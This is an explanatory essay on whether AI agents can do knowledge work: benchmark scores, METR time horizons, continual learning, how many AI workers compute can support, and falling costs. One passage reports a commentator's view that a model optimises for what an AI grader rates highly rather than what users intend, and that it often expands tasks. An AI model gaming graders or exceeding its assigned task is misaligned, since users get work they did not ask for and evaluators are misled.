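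AI systems have become much better at operating computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model uses a computer's programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the times come from simulations. Aschenbrenner listed ordinary computer use among the things his remote worker still lacked in 2024, and these results suggest the gap is closing. An office assistant who did eight such tasks a day at Astra's success rate would still get about two wrong.

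Scores fall when a test requires a longer sequence of work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. On a partial-credit version of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra gained another 5.2 points. Partial credit helps researchers compare models, but it can overstate how useful a system would be as a worker, since a client may have no use for an unfinished tax return.

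AA-AnalystAgent is one of two newer tests that measure consistency more directly. A model must answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. If every question were equally hard, its success rate on a single attempt would be about 91 percent (0.91^5 ≈ 0.625). If it always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, the rate would be 62.5 percent. The actual rate is somewhere between the two. An employer who sees only the average can't tell how often the same request will get a different answer when it is repeated.

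Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, is stricter still. Its main score is zero for any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, however good the rest is. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. That ratio doesn't show how often a law firm could use either model's work unchanged.

Some tests give no instructions. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into an unfamiliar, game-like environment, where it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Human testers solve essentially all the environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which removed that reasoning after every move. Much of the difference seems to come from keeping track of what has already been tried, which a harness can do for the model. ARC Prize,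 which runs the test, cautions that its environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. They also don't test whether an agent can adapt when people change their minds about what they want.

### Research as a whole job

AI companies have an unusual advantage in testing AI workers because they can watch them in their own offices. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the priorities, so it is closer to a capable assistant than to a colleague with his own project. OpenAI also reported that a human had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

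OpenAI published newer figures in November. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. If failures came at a constant rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46 percent would fall to 21. The actual figure of 35 percent is much higher, and METR's tests show the same gradual decline as tasks get longer.

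The agents' success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 72 percent of those that involved answering technical questions. They succeeded in only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models for users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff now delegate harder tasks, or overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks the agents would probably fail.

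Staff who worked on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Pre-training specialists said they had developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited an agent with important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed that he was the better judge of ideas but wasn't at all sure this would last. Staff have a strong motive to believe in their own judgement, though their employer would presumably be glad to report that the models' judgement was better.

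Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge someone else's attempt at their own question harshly. But OpenAI's staff describe the same split between engineering and research, and here the agents had whole projects to themselves.

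The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money, and beyond which the human is the better buy. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further one-percent speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

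Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised version, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The models' expenditure horizons, the budgets above which a human was better value, ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

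These results fit a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents are quick and cheap at the easy part of a problem but fall behind as budget and difficulty grow. They don't settle what happens next, since METR considers the cost of the human work very uncertain and GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the six. The contributors also said they had spent most of their own time on ideas that didn't work, so a low success rate doesn't by itself distinguish an AI researcher from a human one.

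### The messy part of work

Critics of METR object that its tasks leave out what makes a job hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* takes much of its case from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software must be able to score every answer, which leaves less room for open-ended work and for judgement about what is worth doing. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to limit its use of a scarce resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in few of the tasks. The director's software job differs on all four counts, since the worker has to deal with six scientists, limited computing time and ten years of data that it must not ruin.

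Lee adds that in real workplaces people may not know at first which task needs doing, goals may change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Witkin also criticises METR for relying on the times of a small and unrepresentative sample of people. If they were slow, the tasks would look longer than they are, and every horizon would be too long. But he goes too far in concluding that the graph gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. An AI system that cannot finish a clean, well-described task of one week is unlikely to finish a messy one, so the horizon is useful as a rough upper limit. In 2023 that limit was a few minutes, which ruled out most jobs, while a limit of a working week rules out far fewer.

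Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects instead to the vertical axis. He praises METR's care in building its problems but thinks human time is the wrong measure of their difficulty. One of the tasks, writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, takes experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Part of that time must go into reading a 3,000-word specification and typing out rules, which a model does in moments. METR partly answers this objection by requiring that a long task be one connected piece of work, which excludes tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. But this requirement doesn't make human hours a measure of difficulty for machines. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of similar length, which suggests that Marcus has a point.

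METR largely agrees with its critics, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its horizons describe a newcomer's work in a few technical fields, on tasks much "cleaner" than paid labour. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Code that passes every test can still be unacceptable to colleagues, and in later work the agents' performance dropped substantially when METR scored the results as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

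METR defends its estimate of the trend in time horizons more firmly than its estimates of their length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data. Growth was similarly exponential but began from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI worker could therefore have a horizon of a week in programming but only minutes in another part of the same job.

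The November update tests some of what the critics said was missing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The article plausibly attributes these results to the way developers train models. They reward success, which works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer at once, but is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction.

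In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than their benchmark scores predict. Using what Google and OpenAI report from their own offices, he calculates that the systems reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is that high only after he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The lengths predicted from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

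Naam's comparison is the most direct test of the messiness objection so far, and the gap is too wide to ignore, though it is less damning than the factors suggest. METR never measured the predicted horizons, which are extrapolated from a general capability index. Naam also notes that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers on whom METR's scale is based. If the full factor of ten applied here, the remaining gap would be a factor of three or four, which would still reduce a predicted day of work to a couple of hours.

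The companies' figures also come from places with nearly ideal conditions for AI workers. The staff know the models well, the work is mostly code, and a person is nearby to explain what a task was for. On this evidence, the director could reasonably give an AI worker several days of programming if the result is easy to check. She couldn't yet give it the former student's whole job and stop supervising it. The middle form of the forecast, which covers any job at a computer, requires that she could.

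Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help a model follow unclear instructions. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as substantially better at understanding what users intend. Two months later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that its successor solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant, and that it often expands the task. He bases this on his own impressions and on reactions he collected from users, most of them negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company has more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

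## Whether an AI worker can learn on the job

A new technician slows the laboratory down in her first few weeks because she asks where everything is and repeats measurements that the others know are useless. By her sixth month she knows that one instrument drifts on warm days and that a former student labelled his samples a day late. She learned this without being told, by finding the causes of odd results, and she changed how she worked.

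AI researchers call lasting improvement from experience "continual learning". An AI worker without it might do its first job well but be no better by its hundredth.

### Why a model stays a newcomer

A model's skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and companies freeze the weights before they release a model. When the director tells an instance that it has mixed up two instruments, her correction goes into its working context and can guide the rest of its task, but it doesn't change the weights. A new instance tomorrow will make the same mistake unless somebody passes the correction on.

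Companies have good reasons to freeze a model's weights. A network stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights, so training it on something new can destroy skills it already had. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer published by Transformer in early 2026, says it still affects large language models. A model that learned from every conversation would also learn from malicious users.

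In the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks models lack something like sleep. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that he fills up a "context window" during the day and his brain distils it into its weights overnight. He would like a model to review what happened, generate practice material from it, and perhaps train a small set of weights for each user.

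### What companies use instead

The simplest substitute is a long working context, which keeps everything the instance has read available word for word. Karpathy compares the context to working memory and the knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much.

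At that rate, a context of a million tokens takes 320 gigabytes per instance. If an AI worker produced 240,000 tokens of thought a week, the human pace that Aschenbrenner assumed, it would fill a million tokens in about four weeks. Six months of work would take over six million tokens and about two terabytes. Newer designs can need much less storage, but in early 2026 the longest available contexts were still around one or two million tokens, and users reported that models handled very long ones worse.

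A harness can also write notes to a file or database, search them at the start of a later task, and put the relevant ones into the context. Ada, the lasting agent with eleven values, works this way. Notes keep exact facts for as long as anyone wants them, a person can correct them, and they survive a switch to another model. But they omit whatever nobody thought to write down, and a good note is useless if the search misses it. Automatic summaries of a long session can also leave out important details. Patel (2025) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

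Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a firm's own examples. In the popular method, low-rank adaptation, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts a small set of extra weights, about the size of a short phone video. This works well for teaching habits, such as the laboratory's way of writing up results, and uses no space in the model's context. But it works poorly for large new skills, and someone first has to collect examples of good work. The extra weights also fit only one model, so the firm must repeat the training when it switches to a better one.

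The AI company can periodically train a new version, mixing old material with the new so that the model forgets less. Retraining can add new skills for every customer at once. But the company decides when to retrain, and the model won't learn about the drifting instrument unless the laboratory hands over its records. Even then, those records would be a tiny part of the training text.

Google researchers have tried to build lasting memory into the model itself. Their Titans design adds a small module that adjusts its weights whenever something unexpected happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with slower ones that retain older knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests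 didn't show whether the model could learn new skills in real settings, and the largest version had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Patel's argument

Patel approached the question as an employer. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and kept hiring people. His argument has five steps.

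1. Employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models learn within a session and then lose it. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions improved after he had rewritten about four paragraphs, but the next session started from nothing.
3. Better instructions can't make up for the loss. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next one. No student would learn to play from the notes.
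4. Training with rewards can't make up for it either, because somebody has to build a practice environment for every small part of the job. His editors improved by noticing things for themselves.
5. There is no obvious way to fit continuous learning into present models, so it will take years (he gave even odds for 2032).

He concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected far more data on office work.

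The saxophone example is persuasive about beginners, but a current model is rarely a beginner. It is more like a session musician who already plays well and has to learn a particular band's preferences. Written notes would help a lot with that.

In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the claim about training with rewards. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does when it strengthens whatever led to a reward. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and need more examples for each lesson. He considers both differences of degree, and both are shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, though no company had made it easy to use.

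Greenblatt also argued that other weaknesses mattered more for most work, since agents in mid-2025 couldn't match what a programmer could do in three hours. That argument is much weaker now that time horizons have grown to perhaps a working week on clean technical tasks. As AI workers get better at the first week of a job, employers will notice more that they haven't improved by the tenth.

Karpathy is much more critical of reinforcement learning, because a single reward at the end of a long attempt strengthens every step that led to it, including the mistakes, whereas a person would review which parts had gone well. He gave four reasons why nobody would yet hire an agent as they would an intern: it isn't intelligent enough, it can't handle enough kinds of input besides text, it can't use a computer properly, and it doesn't remember what people tell it. Models have since become better at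 using computers, which weakens that objection, but the one about memory holds up much better.

In 1989 Yann LeCun trained a network to read handwritten digits, the earliest Karpathy knows of that learned the way modern ones do. LeCun thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, there is a limit to what better memory can do for language models. That limit could still be high enough for employers, since a system could fall well short of human-level intelligence and still learn how one firm does its bookkeeping.

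AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) also argues, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But teaching the skills in advance can be useful even if models could learn them on the job. Firms prefer accountants who already know Excel, however fast the others could learn it, and an AI company has to teach the skill only once for millions of instances.

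### Whether the job requires it

In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei when an AI video editor would be as good as a human editor with six months on the job. Amodei replied that such a system would watch the old interviews, go through the history of edits, read what the audience had written, ask the staff questions, and then do the work.

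Amodei's larger claim was that continual learning may not be necessary. He argued that broad training gives a model more knowledge than any employee has, and that it can learn the particulars of a job from its context, though somewhat less well and less lastingly than a person would. A context of a million tokens holds as much text as a person could read in days or weeks. He thought broad knowledge and learning in context might be enough for his "country of geniuses", though he wasn't sure. He called longer contexts an engineering problem and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

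Amodei's best evidence was programming, where he rarely hears users complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that a codebase is a written memory of the work, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support, arguing that a model doesn't need to learn on the job if it can read in its context what a newcomer needs six months to absorb. They mostly agree about programming but disagree about how many other jobs are like it.

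An AI programmer that joins a team with a well-documented codebase can read the code, the tests and the reasons for past changes in minutes, because they are all in text. If it finds out why a strange line is there, it can add a comment for the next instance. But reading isn't always enough. When Karpathy built a small chatbot system called nanochat, he wrote his own routine to coordinate eight chips, and the coding agents kept recommending the standard one, which they had seen far more often in training. Patel also cited a 2025 study in which developers who used AI tools on code they knew well were about 20 percent less productive, although they felt more productive. Both cases involve models several generations old, and Amodei's answer now looks largely right for this job.

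An AI worker would find it hard to learn some of what a manager with a team of twelve knows. She knows which supplier's delivery dates to believe, which engineer says "nearly done" a week too early, and whom to call before a proposal goes to the board. Hardly any of this is written down, and she might struggle to explain some of it. An AI worker could question her staff and read every message they had sent in the past year, which no new manager does. It could probably work out from the dates who tends to be late, but it would miss what people said in the corridor.

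The feedback the manager gets is also slow and ambiguous. If a good engineer leaves in November, the reason may be a remark in March or a better offer. The two weaknesses Greenblatt identifies, unreliable self-assessment and the need for many examples, would do the most harm here. A firm could record every meeting to give the AI worker more to read, but people who know they are being recorded may stop saying useful things.

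### Experiments with memory

Many memory tests check whether a system can recall facts from a long conversation, but it may recall them without getting better at its work. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *MemGym* that memory systems developed on such tests transfer poorly to coding and web navigation. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) also reports that agents with high scores often fail to adapt over the long term or reuse their skills.

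*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured improvement directly by running each system both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start on every problem. The benchmark has six series of problems, each with a hidden pattern that the system can discover as it works. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names, where electronics prices are in cents and all others are in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it makes. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system learned earlier is no longer true.

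The gain measures how much of the possible improvement a system achieves through experience: (score with experience − score without experience) / (maximum score − score without experience). A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 percent.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
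| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Complete history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

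The best system captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues emphasise that simply keeping the history worked better than purpose-built memory. That holds for ACE and for the notepads on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But Mem0 only matched the plain history on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the history on Gemini 3.1 Pro (a gain of 9.4 percent against 6.2 percent). Agents often drew a wrong conclusion early and stuck to it despite the feedback. A more capable model didn't necessarily learn more, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 19.5 percent with its complete history.

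Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the job. Claude Code captured 65 percent of the possible gain in sales forecasting and 44 percent in the database series. The top-ranked system learned almost nothing in a series on disease data, where misleading correlations hid the real pattern. This task is the most like the manager's. Each series was only tens of problems long, which favours keeping complete histories because they still fit in the context. Asawa and colleagues didn't test methods that change the weights.

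*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests newer models on work closer to a real job. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, with each assignment building on the earlier ones. In one series, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent works out which later fixes affect the team's chip, uses that list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice to customers. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, and a failure ends the series.

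The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of all assignments and finished 28 of the 120 series, with one chance to correct each failed submission. The 47.7 percent counts every assignment it never reached as a failure, so it doesn't show that the system's work got worse as a series went on. It passed 86 percent of the first assignments and between 66 and 85 percent of the later ones it reached, although the later checklists were longer. The series it found difficult had mostly ended by then, which inflates the later pass rates.

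These scores can't show how much of the success came from learning. Measuring that, as *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges, would take a second run in which, before each new series, the agents lose what they have retained. The harness also matters, since the same six models averaged 28.2 percent in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 percent in OpenClaw. Neither benchmark compares the agents with new employees, so a gain of 25 percent could be close to what a person would manage or far below it.

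### One lesson for every copy

When the technician understands the drifting instrument, her colleagues benefit only as far as she explains it to them. A firm can copy an AI worker's notes to two hundred instances in seconds. It can also copy an instance's whole context, so that all two hundred start with everything the first one has seen. Patel therefore expects that once continual learning works, a single AI that could combine what all its copies learn would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. It might then become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. He doesn't expect this to happen suddenly, because the first versions of continual learning will be partial. In December 2025 he thought that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years.

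Combining lessons is harder than copying them. A thousand instances will write a thousand sets of notes, some of which contradict each other, and training one model on all of them brings back the problem of catastrophic forgetting. A drug company that has spent six months teaching an AI worker won't want the lessons to reach a competitor through the model's next version. Mistaken lessons would spread as easily as sound ones. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that safety tests done before a model's release may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning afterwards.

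Copying also lets a firm afford more expensive training. Suppose teaching an AI worker a job costs fifty times as much as training a person. If a thousand instances then do that job, the cost per instance is a twentieth of the cost of training a person, so slow and wasteful learning may be good enough for bookkeeping or customer support. Copying would help little with the manager's knowledge, which is about twelve particular people and would be of little use to anyone else.

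## How many AI workers could be run, and at what price

The laboratory director's two hundred AI workers run on chips that every other employer wants too. How many workers there can be in total comes down to a division:

number of AI workers = computing power available for inference ÷ computing power each worker needs

The number of AI workers that could be run is the total computing power available divided by the computing power each worker needs. Analysts can estimate the total fairly well from chip sales. The amount each worker needs depends on what we count as one worker, and reasonable definitions give estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred.

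### One company's chips, divided two ways

In October 2025 Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Chips reach only part of their top speed when running AI models (Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent), so this hardware could carry out about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day.

The older method divides that number by the number of operations a human brain does in a day. A common guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day, which gives about 116,000 workers, or roughly 100,000. This may be too low, because it counts a brain's operations day and night. Counting only eight hours a day would give about 350,000. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many operations a brain does, and a model doesn't have to work the way a brain does.

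The newer method counts tokens:

1. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI's chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI checked this against usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, make 16 trillion tokens, and other companies' use of the model adds perhaps a quarter. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and settled on 19 trillion.
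2. People think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that makes 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens.
3. Nineteen trillion divided by 240,000 is about 80 million workers.

The chips are the same in both methods. By the token count, a day's work takes at most 1.4 × 10^17 operations, and by the brain count it takes 600 times that. Epoch AI says its approach and the brain-based one differ by a factor of about 500, although its rounded figures of 80 million and 100,000 differ by a factor of 800.

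Epoch AI's headline estimate is lower, at 7 million, because the 80 million assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. It may be worth more in translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person does, but it seems to be worth less in programming. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Dividing the total daily tokens by those numbers gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined this range with the 80 million and got a median of 7 million, about 70 times the brain-based figure, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

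The METR-based range is the better guide, at least for programming, because it measures what a model uses to finish a piece of work and doesn't depend on guesses about how fast people think, which vary widely. Aschenbrenner assumed 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Epoch AI's rate, and at that rate the same chips could run about 400 million workers.

Running the 7 million AI workers would also have taken all of OpenAI's inference chips, which were already in use serving ChatGPT's users. Epoch AI stresses that these workers could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do, so they weren't ready to replace 7 million employees.

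### Estimates for a company and for the world

Like earlier estimates, Amodei's "millions of instances" is based on how many copies of a model could run on the computers that trained it. That number hardly depends on the model's size. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two per token. A cluster that trained a model on D tokens in T days can therefore process about 3D/T tokens a day. For 15 trillion tokens and 100 days, that is 450 billion tokens a day, enough for 1.9 million workers at 240,000 tokens a day each. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number would be lower. But a company whose AI workers earned more than they cost would rent more computers, so the number of workers isn't limited to what the training cluster can run.

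AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of its AI on 6 percent of its computing power. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, so together they would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains that the scenario also predicts by then.

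*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal site 01.me, gives a lower worldwide count, estimated in March 2026 at 6.8 million AI workers. It adds that these workers could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, because they write 10 to 100 times as fast. They lose this advantage on jobs that involve menus and mouse clicks, because agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same task and had to wait for the same programs to load.

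Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of memory instead. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), very fast memory mounted beside the processor, and its supply limits how many the industry can build. Li and Bye take the HBM that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027 and calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, it could equip. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They count each session that runs without a break as one agent, and assume the kind of model that coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code use.

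Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run on frontier models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so these agents would supply the hours of 140 to 700 million employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model whose weights anyone can download, and they would supply the hours of 8 billion employees.

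These totals assume that all the hardware runs agents. AI companies also need chips to train models and run experiments, and Li and Bye's revenue estimate assumes that only 20 percent of computing power is used for paid inference. If the same share ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million frontier agents, working as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees. Slow construction of data centres could also delay their arrival.

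An hour of an agent's work is also not equivalent to an hour of an employee's. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, according to its report *Our latest work*.

| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as a worker | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by brain | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 10^15 operations a second | About 100,000 |
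| Epoch AI, by thought | The same | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, by finished task | The same | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | A copy at 50 times human speed | About 1 million |
| 01.me | The world's, March 2026 | A "digital employee" | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | All memory shipped 2025–2027 | One session that never stops | 33 to 171 million |
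| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | The same | About 1.9 billion |

### Experience takes up memory

The number of agents per chip falls steeply as each agent's working context grows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025.

To produce each token, the chips read the model's weights (about 500 gigabytes) and the user's stored context. They read the weights once for all the users they are serving, but read each user's context separately. That context takes up about 0.27 gigabytes at 8,500 tokens and would take up about 4 gigabytes at 128,000, and longer contexts also require more computation. The theoretical speeds were too high, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 real test runs, then calculated what all the chips could do together.

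| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The last column shows how many users the chips could serve at 35 tokens a second each, which Epoch AI considers about the slowest speed users will accept. The same chips serve one-fortieth as many users in the bottom row as in the top row.

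The number of AI workers that can be run depends partly on how much context each one carries, and a long context is their main substitute for learning on the job. Two hundred workers who each start with a short brief need few chips. If each carries months of the laboratory's history in its context, the same two hundred could need as many chips as several thousand workers with short briefs. Estimates that hundreds of millions of AI workers could be run are mostly for workers with short contexts.

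### The falling price of a fixed ability

Employers care more about what an AI worker costs than about how many could exist. In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman estimated in Epoch AI's report *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the same performance becomes about 13 times cheaper in a year.

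They used two mathematics tests, one science test and two puzzle tests. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at a given date, counting the full cost, including the tokens the model used for thinking. The Portuguese technology site Pplware gives an example in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. OpenAI's o3 answered 81 percent of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at $0.0004 per question.

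The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66 percent a quarter, a rate that would make it 75 times cheaper in a year. Two years later, the price is falling by 32 percent a quarter, or nearly fivefold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without having tested it, that a company with a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is the loss of that extra profit, which can happen only once for each ability.

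*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline in price, of 5 to 10 times a year, on tests that also included software engineering. It attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition. Hardware contributes less than people tend to assume. According to Epoch AI's chip price data, Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year over nine years.

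In an earlier and better-known analysis, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But newer models often use many more tokens on each question, so the later studies measure the cost of the whole answer.

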